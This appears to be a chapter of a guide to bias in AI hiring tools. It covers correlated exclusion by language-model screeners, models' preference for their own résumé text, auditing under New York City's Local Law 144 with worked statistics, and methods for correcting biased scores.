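Asking a model for its opinions can't replace such a test. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements comparing older and younger workers, and all ten favoured older workers.

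### When many employers use similar screeners

An unfair rejection does less harm if the next employer doesn't make the same mistake. Bone and colleagues note that human discrimination in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment varied widely between companies, whereas models with similar training may all reject the same people.

Suppose that four employers each interview 40% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, an applicant fails at all four with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. If they all use one model that gives the same answer every time, the figure is 60%. Most cases fall in between, and in general

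share rejected by all n employers = average over applicants of (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is an applicant's chance of passing at each employer. For a given average p, the share rises as applicants' chances become more unequal.

Suppose half the applicants are strong, with a 60% chance of an interview at each employer, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. Half of each group are older. A biased employer lowers older applicants' chances by five percentage points and raises younger applicants' by five, so it still interviews 40% of applicants overall.

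| How the four employers decide | Older applicants rejected by all | Younger applicants rejected by all | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated decisions | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| They agree on who is strong | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| They also have age biases, two in each direction | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| They also all favour younger applicants | 28% | 17% | 22% |
| One model, always the same answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |

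Agreement about qualifications raises the total, and shared bias determines who bears it.

Bone and colleagues found the same division in their data. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. To find out why, they measured two kinds of agreement between models. They measured shared bias by correlating, between pairs of models, the changes in callback rate when the profile's race, sex or age changed. They measured other agreement by averaging each applicant's callback rate over all eight versions of their profile, which removes those signals, and correlating the averages.

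Post-training raised the average correlation between models' biases by 0.09 and the correlation between the parts of their choices unrelated to the applicant's group by 0.38. Most of the rise in exclusion therefore came from agreement on things other than group, probably qualifications. Measures of how well applicants matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Shared bias had more effect on how exclusion was distributed across groups. With the post-trained models, exclusion averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age.

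The threefold rise probably overstates the effect of post-training on a labour market. In two of the base models, Granite 4 and Moonlight, none of the three measures of match had a detectable effect on which applicant the model chose. A model that ignores the profiles and always picks the first one gives everybody a callback rate of exactly 50%, which doesn't count as a rejection. Some of the apparent diversity among base models may therefore come from models that ignore the profiles, which no sensible employer would use for screening.

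The level of exclusion also depends heavily on how exclusion is defined. When the models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, the post-trained models excluded between 47% and 55% of applicants in each group, while the base models excluded less than 1%. Every model compared the same two applicants for the same vacancy, so 17.3% is the share who lose a particular contest with almost every model. It doesn't mean that 17.3% of jobseekers would never get an interview, because somebody who loses to one strong rival may do well against others.

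Even so, the finding about older and younger applicants holds under both methods, and no employer could discover it by testing only its own screener. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run a standard test across firms.

### Résumés that the screening model wrote

Applicants increasingly use language models too. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. The models based each summary on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one without seeing the rest of the résumé.

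After adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, meaning it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own version even when human judges thought the other was better. The preference was weaker but still present when the models only polished the applicant's own summary.

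It is less clear whether a model favours its own writing or machine writing in general. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of GPT-4o and Llama, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. With human judgements of quality as the baseline, no model showed a significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. Either kind of preference would put an applicant who writes unaided at a disadvantage.

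In a simulation, each model shortlisted four applicants from ten summaries, five written by people and five by the model. Applicants who had used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation did not separately adjust for writing quality, so some of this advantage may reflect clearer prose. Writing quality is still a construct-irrelevant factor if the job doesn't involve writing.

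Telling the model to ignore who wrote the summary reduced the preference from 79 points to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's preference to 30. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would cut it to 41, so much of the reduction could come from adding random votes. An employer who tries this should check that the panel can still identify good applications.

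### What a paired test misses

A paired test that changes only names can't detect bias against anything else in the application. Suppose that 30% of women and 10% of men applying for a job have taken a career break, and that a model passes 50% of applicants without a break and 20% of those with one. It passes 41% of the women and 47% of the men. Swapping a woman's name for a man's leaves the break on the résumé, so the result doesn't change and the paired test shows a gap of zero.

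Whether the six-point gap is a bias depends on whether people who have taken a break do the job less well. The investigator can measure how much the model penalises breaks by running a second paired test that adds or removes one, but the employer needs evidence on job performance to judge whether the penalty is justified. All ten models in Guey and colleagues' study gave answers favouring the view that candidates with employment gaps are equally capable, but again, these answers don't show how the models would treat such a candidate's résumé.

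Removing names has the same weakness. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signals of race and sex from the teachers' files, the selection-rate ratios barely changed, and a simple model could still predict both quite accurately from what remained.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried a broader version of the paired test. The method resets every listed signal of group membership in a person's record and scores the record again, so it can't detect a proxy that nobody has listed. Correcting the decisions that changed after this reset narrowed the gap in selection rates but did not close it, because features classed as merit also carried information about the group.

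As well as running a paired test, an employer should compare pass rates among its real applicants and investigate any gap that the test doesn't explain. It also needs to check that the screener selects people who can do the job, because a model that always chose the first applicant on the list would pass any paired test that balanced the order in which applicants appeared.

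## Running an audit and meeting audit laws

An employer can learn about its screening software by running paired tests and comparing pass rates, but outsiders have little reason to trust the results. An audit is a test documented well enough for someone else to check. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, so its experience is the main evidence on how compulsory audits work.

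### Planning the audit

Suppose a retail chain uses a vendor's software to score applicants for shop jobs. The auditor first chooses which decision and which group of applicants to test. For example, she might use the chain's records to check which applicants for sales jobs in New York got an interview between January and June. Asking whether the software is fair would be too vague, because the chain may interview everyone who scores above 60 in one region and everyone who scores above 75 in another. She also records the software version and every cutoff used in those months, since a change in March would mean she was testing two systems.

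The auditor's relationship to the audited organisation also matters. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors it hires and third-party auditors it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, accept that the audited company may pay the auditor, as in financial auditing, given strong safeguards. These could include a ban on selling the client other services and legal liability for false assurance.

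Next she needs access to the system. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should have at least black-box access, which means she can submit any application and see the output. This is enough for paired tests, and it protects the vendor's code and training data. She cannot learn from it how real applicants fared, so she also needs the chain's records of past decisions.

The auditor can run the tests herself or check tests that the company has run. In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the auditor checks the company's tests, partly because an auditor who has run the tests is a poor judge of whether they were rigorous. But an auditor who only checks documents depends on the company's honesty. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, write from an auditing firm's experience that auditors rely on data supplied by the client.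 They suggest that regulators rerun a small random share of audits in full, with the system in operation. An auditor can do a smaller version of this by running a few hundred of the recorded applications through the software again and checking that the scores match.

The auditor then obtains data on applicants' groups and chooses which comparisons to make before she sees any results. A chain with five cutoffs and three job types has 15 sets of pass rates, so an auditor who chose after seeing them could nearly always find one that looked good.

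The audit report should give the number of applicants and passes in each group, so that readers can recalculate the ratios. It should also give the software version, the dates, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the name of whoever must act on the findings.

### How many applicants a comparison needs

A selection-rate ratio doesn't show how much of a gap could be due to chance. The usual test divides the gap in pass rates by its expected random variation:

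z = (pass rate A − pass rate B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where p is the pass rate for both groups combined and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. If the groups' true pass rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

Suppose that 40% of group A and 30% of group B pass, with 100 applicants in each. The combined rate is 35%, so

z = 0.10 / √(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.02) = 1.5.

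The ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The table also shows two other cases. Its fourth column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

| Pass rates | Applicants per group | Ratio | Plausible range for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 100 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.10 | 1.5 |
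| 40% and 30% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.85 | 4.7 |
| 40% and 36% | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 5.8 |

In the last case, the software comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. That doesn't settle whether the gap is large enough to matter. If the 10,000 group B applicants had passed at group A's rate, 400 more of them would have got interviews.

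Small audits can miss real gaps and show false ones. If the true pass rates are 40% and 30%, an audit with 100 people per group has about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant gap. It takes about 360 people per group to raise that chance to 80%. If both groups truly pass at 40%, about one in five audits with 100 people per group will show a pass-rate ratio below 0.8 by chance.

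Comparing many groups makes false alarms much more common. Under New York City's rules, an auditor combines two sexes with seven categories of race and ethnicity and compares each of the 14 resulting groups with the one that did best. Suppose every group has 100 applicants and a true pass rate of 40%. By chance, the highest of the 14 observed rates will average about 48% and the lowest about 32%, a ratio of roughly 0.66. An auditor should therefore name the most important comparisons in advance and apply a stricter threshold to the rest.

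Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, because it determines who has to produce the evidence. If the auditor presumes that the software is fair, the chain with 100 applicants per group and a ratio of 0.75 passes the audit. If she presumes that the ratio is below 0.8 until the data rule that out, the same chain fails. Under this second presumption, even a chain where 40% of applicants in each group pass would need about 230 applicants per group before the plausible range excluded 0.8. That requirement is practical for a vendor with millions of applicants. A small employer could never meet it from its own records, but with black-box access its auditor can create as many paired applications as she needs.

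### Applicants whose group is unknown

Employers usually learn applicants' race and sex from a voluntary form, and many applicants leave it blank. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published under the New York law and found that 83% reported missing data on race or sex for some applicants. In several audits, more applicants had missing data than complete data.

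Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. The lowest possible pass rate for a group assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to it and failed. The highest assumes that they all belonged to it and passed:

lowest rate = known passes / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known passes + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants).

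Suppose that group A's pass rate is 40%, and 72 of 200 known applicants in group B pass (36%). The reported ratio is 0.90. If another 50 applicants left the form blank, group B's true rate could be anywhere from 72/250 (29%) to 122/250 (49%), and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.22.

On this assumption, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers had enough information could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

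The auditor can narrow the range by counting how many of the applicants with missing data passed. If 18 of the 50 passed, at most 32 of those who failed could belong to group B, so the group's pass rate could be no lower than 72/232, or 31%. The ratio then lies between 0.78 and 1.03. New York City requires employers to publish how many applicants are in the unknown category but not how many of them passed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding the number who passed.

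Another option is to infer race from surname and address. The usual method takes the racial mix of people with a given surname in the census and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of the country's Black residents and 0.3% of its White residents. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.6 × 0.1 to 0.4 × 0.3, or 1 to 2, so the probability is 33%.

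Errors in these guesses can hide a gap between groups. If 20% of the people labelled as each group really belong to the other, true pass rates of 40% and 30% appear as 38% and 32%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the software seems to pass the four-fifths rule. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose White applicants pass at 40%. Half of Black applicants live in mostly White areas and also pass at 40%, while the other half pass at 30%. The true ratio is 0.875, but if the method labels the Black applicants in mostly White areas as White, the ratio appears to be 0.75.

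The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the audit law, and its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), bars inferred data from the required audits. An employer can still use inference in a separate internal check, preferably after testing the inference method on applicants who stated their race.

New York City lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that this can exclude the people the law is meant to protect, and they want the city to drop the rule. Women of two or more races make up 1.83% of the city's population, and Native American women make up 0.11%.

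The rule's main flaw is that it uses a percentage, when statistical reliability depends on the number of people. In a pool of 50,000 applicants, 2% is 1,000 people, which is plenty for a comparison, while 5% of 400 applicants is only 20. It would be better to publish the counts for every group, except where they could identify someone, and to mark ratios based on too few people to interpret.

### What New York City requires

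New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the software every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the software on them. The audit must report pass rates and selection-rate ratios, which the city calls impact ratios, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

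The law sets no minimum for the ratio. DCWP's guidance confirms that an employer needn't take any specific action because of an audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Publicity is meant to push employers towards fairer software and let applicants avoid the rest.

New York City's AI hiring law covers only software that must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) takes this to mean that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore buy the same product and only one of them need an audit, depending on how each uses the score. The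 law also excludes software that searches for potential candidates before they apply.

### What the ratio leaves out

If the software passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates the ratio from those results. If it gives them a score instead, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample, regardless of the cutoff the employer uses.

The median rule can conceal a large gap. Suppose that two groups of equal size both average 60 and that their scores follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 12 in group A and 9 in group B. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews people who score above 75, 10.6% of group A and 4.8% of group B get an interview, and the real ratio is 0.45. Before the rule took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Local Law 144* that neither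 it nor an earlier proposal to compare average scores can reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, which later became one of the most frequent auditors under the law. Reporting the ratio at several cutoffs, including the employer's own, would solve most of the problem.

The required audit also leaves out age and disability, and its ratios don't account for who was qualified. It covers only the software's output, so it doesn't show whom managers then hired.

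A group ratio also doesn't identify which rejected applicants an employer should reconsider. Barach proposes finding them by resetting group signals. On census records used as a stand-in for job applications, reviewing the 5% of decisions that this method ranked highest found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers went by group alone. Barach counted a candidate as harmed if resetting those same signals turned a rejection into a pass, so the result mainly shows that the method can rank its own findings.

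### Whose applicants are in the data

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same software, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or is using the software for the first time.

Suppose ten employers each contribute 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. At nine of them, 40% of both groups pass. The tenth uses a different cutoff, and 40% of group A but only 20% of group B pass. Over all ten, the pass rates are 40% for group A and 38% for group B, so the tenth employer can publish a ratio of 0.95 even though the ratio for its own applicants is 0.50.

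Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit included. They found identical results in reports posted by different companies. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on the video-interview company HireVue's tools seemed likely to share some underlying analyses. The law permits this, but a job applicant can't tell from JetBlue's report how JetBlue's applicants fared.

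An employer without enough data of its own can also use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor had drawn applicants' scores from a random-number generator, and in another, every group had exactly the same pass rate, so neither result measured how the software treats people.

### How few audits appeared

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured how many employers were publishing audit reports and notices to candidates. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly firms that had hired Cornell University graduates, for up to half an hour per employer. After checking the students' findings, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

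The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A firm with no report may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notices by email, or hidden its report where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, because an outsider can confirm that a firm has complied but not that it hasn't. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

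Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report that auditors in those interviews thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

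Employers have a clear incentive to withhold unfavorable audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year without a published audit at $547,500, while a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost far more. Before the study began, one employer withdrew a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the software. Selective publication is the most plausible explanation for the overall pattern, but the researchers couldn't prove it without seeing the unpublished audits.

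Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for reports and found 44, covering the 116 audits in their study. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that few individual ratios were low, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low ratio is enough for an audit to be counted. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Of the sets of results with a low ratio, 59% showed no clear pattern as to which group did worse, which is what chance would tend to produce among many small groups. In the other 41%, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of the White rate.

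More than half the audits also contained a basic error, a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rules require. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, replacing the earlier one.

### Enforcement in practice

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring software, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises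 Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP depends mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone how. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying. The 17 potential violations are also unproven, because nobody has fully investigated them. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

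Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. DCWP should therefore get better at handling the cases it already knows about but still have few ways of finding others. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, through *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

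### When several companies build one system

The New York law makes employers solely responsible for the audit, but they rarely build their own software. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe systems in which one company supplies the program that reads résumés, another the model that ranks them and a third the platform that holds the data. The combined system can discriminate even if each part passes its own test.

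Testing each part of a system separately can miss bias in the combined system. Suppose a résumé reader gets one of the 20 fields wrong on every résumé, so its maker reports 5% error for both applicants trained at home and those trained abroad. The wrong field is a street name for applicants trained at home but years of experience for those trained abroad, who are recorded as having one year too few. A separate ranking model adds five points for each year of experience. Its maker tests it on correct data and finds that both groups average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. When the model ranks applicants using the résumé reader's output, those trained abroad average 55.

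The employer's cutoff then determines how much this matters.

| Cutoff | Trained at home, passed | Trained abroad, passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 75 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.34 |

The system passes the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of 50 but fails badly at 75, although neither supplier has changed anything. The employer can see the unequal results but not the missing year. The company that makes the reader could fix the missing year but doesn't know how the ranking model uses it.

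Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company can see enough of the system to audit all of it, even if everyone cooperates. They support this with a fictional example and a review of research and regulations, but the claim seems too strong. An auditor who can submit complete applications and see the final decisions can detect the problem without knowing its cause. If the suppliers also let her inspect what passes from one program to the next, she can correct the years of experience by hand, run the ranking model again and see the gap disappear. The main obstacle is usually that nobody has to cooperate. A vendor can cite trade secrets, and a platform doesn't have to share applicant data.

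An employer has the most influence over its suppliers before it signs a contract. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that the contract say who must correct which kind of fault, by when and at whose expense. They also want records of which version and cutoff applied to each decision, and a new audit after any important update. In their fictional example, 18 months into the contract, the vendor buys the company that made the ranking model, and the model in use no longer matches its fairness documents. Without version records, nobody can tell whether the bias began before or after the purchase.

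### Who is liable

Two American cases show how responsibility can fall on different companies. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, which the parties settled in 2023, software automatically rejected older applicants. Such an explicit rule is easy to prove once somebody finds it. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor of screening software. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. As Barach notes, the court later granted preliminary certification of a nationwide group of applicants for the age claim. This allows other applicants to join but does not decide whether the software discriminated. An audit that met New York City's minimum would help neither side much on the age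 claim, because it needn't cover age.

Federal enforcement has weakened since the Justice Department's opinion against disparate-impact liability. In theory, weaker enforcement should make employers more willing to publish a low ratio, though they still risk private lawsuits. New York City's law requires the annual calculation even if the EEOC withdraws its guidelines.

States have added their own duties. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to notify workers and applicants. California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep related records for four years. Colorado's AI Act places duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems. Sharma and Molamohammadi give its starting date as June 2026, but Colorado had already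 postponed the law once, so employers there should check which version and date apply.

The European Union's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it is used to recruit staff, decide admission to education or evaluate students' learning. Makers of such software must use representative data, manage risks, keep technical documents and show that the system complies with the law. Organisations that use it must provide human oversight and monitor how it works. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and education, so an organisation should plan from the amended timetable.

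The Act leaves auditors much to interpret. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that "sufficiently representative" data could mean data that match the general population, the workers in an occupation, the people who apply or the people who are qualified. They also note that the Act requires checks for bias but doesn't name a measure. Auditors should state which interpretation they used, because a system could satisfy one and fail another.

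### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Critics argue that a weak audit can do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise ask questions. The civil liberties group ACLU of Florida notes that some news coverage described the New York law as making employers prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, found similar claims from vendors and auditors. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Another company's audit used only test data and displayed every result in green. One auditor said tools had "passed" although group data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

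Even imperfect audits make some data public. Before the law, outsiders had almost no pass rates by race for commercial hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues could expose missing data, random scores and impossible ratios only because employers had to publish audit results. Auditors have also begun to develop shared methods. Lam and colleagues, several of whom work for BABL AI, another frequent auditor under the law, think auditors should state clearly whether a system met the standard, provided that the criteria are public and the auditors have recognised training.

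The reply is convincing for published counts but not for verdicts. Readers can use a table of applicants and passes to calculate the plausible range and discount an audit with too much missing data, but they can't do either with a verdict of "passed". The New York law also sets no standard that a system could pass. A regulator that can't yet enforce a good standard would do better to require the counts, keep them in one public archive and forbid companies from advertising the audit as proof of fairness.

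Even then, it would be hard to know whether audits reduce discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the New York law has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to monitor, because nobody knows how many employers use the software or how the unaudited systems perform. One employer told them that it used such software elsewhere but, to comply with the law, didn't use it for New York jobs. People screen its New York applicants instead, and the law doesn't require audits of human screening.

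## Correcting a biased score or decision rule

An audit can show that a system treats a group unfairly without showing how to fix it. When choosing a correction, it is more useful to start from the fault than from the stage at which the correction is applied, because a correction for the wrong fault can leave the bias in place or add another. Developers usually sort corrections by stage: changes to the data before training, to the model during training or to the scores afterwards.

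| Fault | Correction that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The target understates one group | Choose a new target or have the work rescored | Needs a better measure of the construct |
| Past decisions favoured one group among equally good people | Reweight the training records | Corrects the group's total, not individual decisions |
| One group has too few examples | Collect more, or generate them as BRIDGE does | Does nothing about faulty marks |
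| The model widens a gap or relies on an irrelevant feature | Add a fairness term to training | Someone has to set its strength |
| One cut score produces unequal errors | Use a separate cut for each group | Often illegal |
| The test measures something outside the construct | Use a different assessment | Cost, and the new test needs checking too |

The hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows why a correction should match the cause of the bias. A lower cut score for Black patients would have brought more of them into the programme, but the software would still have ranked them by expected cost, so the sickest patients might not have been at the top. Training the model to predict illness instead of cost changed the ranking.

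### Reweighting the records

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trace reweighting to work published in 2009. The developer gives each training record a weight that depends on the person's group and recorded outcome, and a mistake on a heavily weighted record then counts for more in training. The usual formula is

weight = number expected if group and outcome were unrelated / number actually recorded.

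The recruiters in an earlier example hired 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 equally able women. If sex had made no difference, they would have hired 30 of each.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men rejected | 60 | 1.17 | 70 |
| Women hired | 20 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Women rejected | 80 | 0.875 | 70 |

The model in that example learned to favour rugby players because most of them were men. In the weighted records, recruiters hired 30% of the players and 30% of everyone else, so rugby no longer predicts who was hired. If the training software can't handle weights, the developer can draw a new set of records at random, with each record's chance of being drawn proportional to its weight.

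The weights correct each group's overall success rate but not the individual decisions behind it. If the recruiters had rejected women mainly for career breaks, a break would still predict rejection after reweighting. The formula also assumes that both groups deserve the same success rate. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, equalising the rates trains the model on false information.

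### Adding a penalty to training

Ordinary training makes prediction errors as small as possible. A penalized objective adds the gap between groups:

quantity to minimise = average error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ (lambda) is a number the developer chooses. At each step, the training program calculates both terms on a batch of records and adjusts the model in whichever direction lowers the total. The gap can be a difference in pass rates, in error rates or in average marks.

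Suppose three models are available. The first has a 10% error rate and a 12-point gap, the second has an 11% error rate and a 6-point gap, and the third has a 14% error rate and no gap. With λ at zero, training picks the first. With λ at 0.25, the totals (error plus λ times the gap) are 13, 12.5 and 14, so it picks the second. With λ at 1, it picks the third. Setting λ at 0.25 therefore means accepting up to a quarter of a point of extra error for each point off the gap, a judgement the organisation should make openly.

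A developer can instead set a hard limit on the gap or use adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to guess each person's group from the first model's internal numbers, and the first model is penalized whenever the guess is correct. All these methods require data on people's groups during training, but the finished model can usually score applicants without it. The developer should choose λ using records kept out of training, since a gap that is small on the training data may be larger for new people.

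### Setting a separate cut for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to correct a finished score without retraining anything. Their "equal opportunity" rule gives qualified people the same chance of passing in every group:

1. For each group, take past cases with known outcomes. At every possible cut, calculate the share of qualified people who would pass and the share of unqualified people who would pass.
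2. Pick a target, such as passing 80% of qualified people, and find the cut in each group that meets it.
3. Add up the cost of the mistakes at those cuts, using a stated cost for each false positive and each false negative.
4. Repeat with other targets and keep the cheapest.

Making the false positive rates equal as well is harder, because both rates may not match at any choice of one cut per group. The method then uses two cuts within a group. People above the upper cut pass, people below the lower cut fail, and a weighted coin toss decides for those in between. If the score is less accurate for one group, the rule has to make decisions about the other groups equally inaccurate.

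Hardt and colleagues used 2003 credit scores for 301,536 people to estimate what each rule would cost a hypothetical lender. They assumed the lender profits when at least 82% of borrowers avoid default, and compared each rule with the most profitable set of score cutoffs.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| Same cut for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal chance for people who would not default | 92.8% |
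| Equal chances for both defaulters and non-defaulters | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

With the same cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people who would not have. The profits are only illustrative, since "default" meant falling behind on any account, not on the new loan. Hardt and colleagues argue that their rule shifts the burden of poor prediction from borrowers to the lender, who, unlike borrowers, can pay for better data. They recommend adjusting cutoffs only when better data and inputs are no longer an option.

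### Twenty more passes

In the hiring test used earlier to compare measures, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A passed, as did 380 of the 1,000 in group B. Group B needed 20 more passes to reach a selection-rate ratio of 0.80. Suppose the employer lowers group B's cutoff score until 20 more people pass, 8 of whom are qualified.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 240 | 248 |
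| Qualified, failed | 60 | 52 |
| Unqualified, passed | 140 | 152 |
| Unqualified, failed | 560 | 548 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 17.3% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 21.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The change fixes eight mistakes and makes 12 new ones, so group B has four more errors per 1,000 applicants. Picking the 20 at random from those who failed would have added about 16 errors. But the two groups' error rates, which were equal before, now differ. An employer that had promised equal error rates would have broken its promise in order to meet the four-fifths rule.

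### Equality by making someone worse off

The employer could also have reached 0.80 by failing 25 more people in group A, which would have helped nobody in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that the usual fairness methods routinely level down, because they close a gap in whichever way preserves the most accuracy.

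In the hiring test, for example, people close to the cut are the hardest to classify, so changing their results reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose that in group B, 5 of the 10 people just below the cut are qualified, as are 3 of the 10 below them. Suppose also that in group A, 7 of the 13 people just above the cut are qualified, as are 8 of the 12 above them.

| Way of reaching 0.80 | Extra passes in B | Extra fails in A | Qualified people in A who lose a pass | Net extra errors |
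|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B only | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Lower A only | 0 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Do some of each | 10 | 13 | 7 | 1 |

Software set to reach 0.80 with the fewest errors will choose the mixed route. That route helps half as many people in group B as raising B alone would, and it fails seven qualified people in group A.

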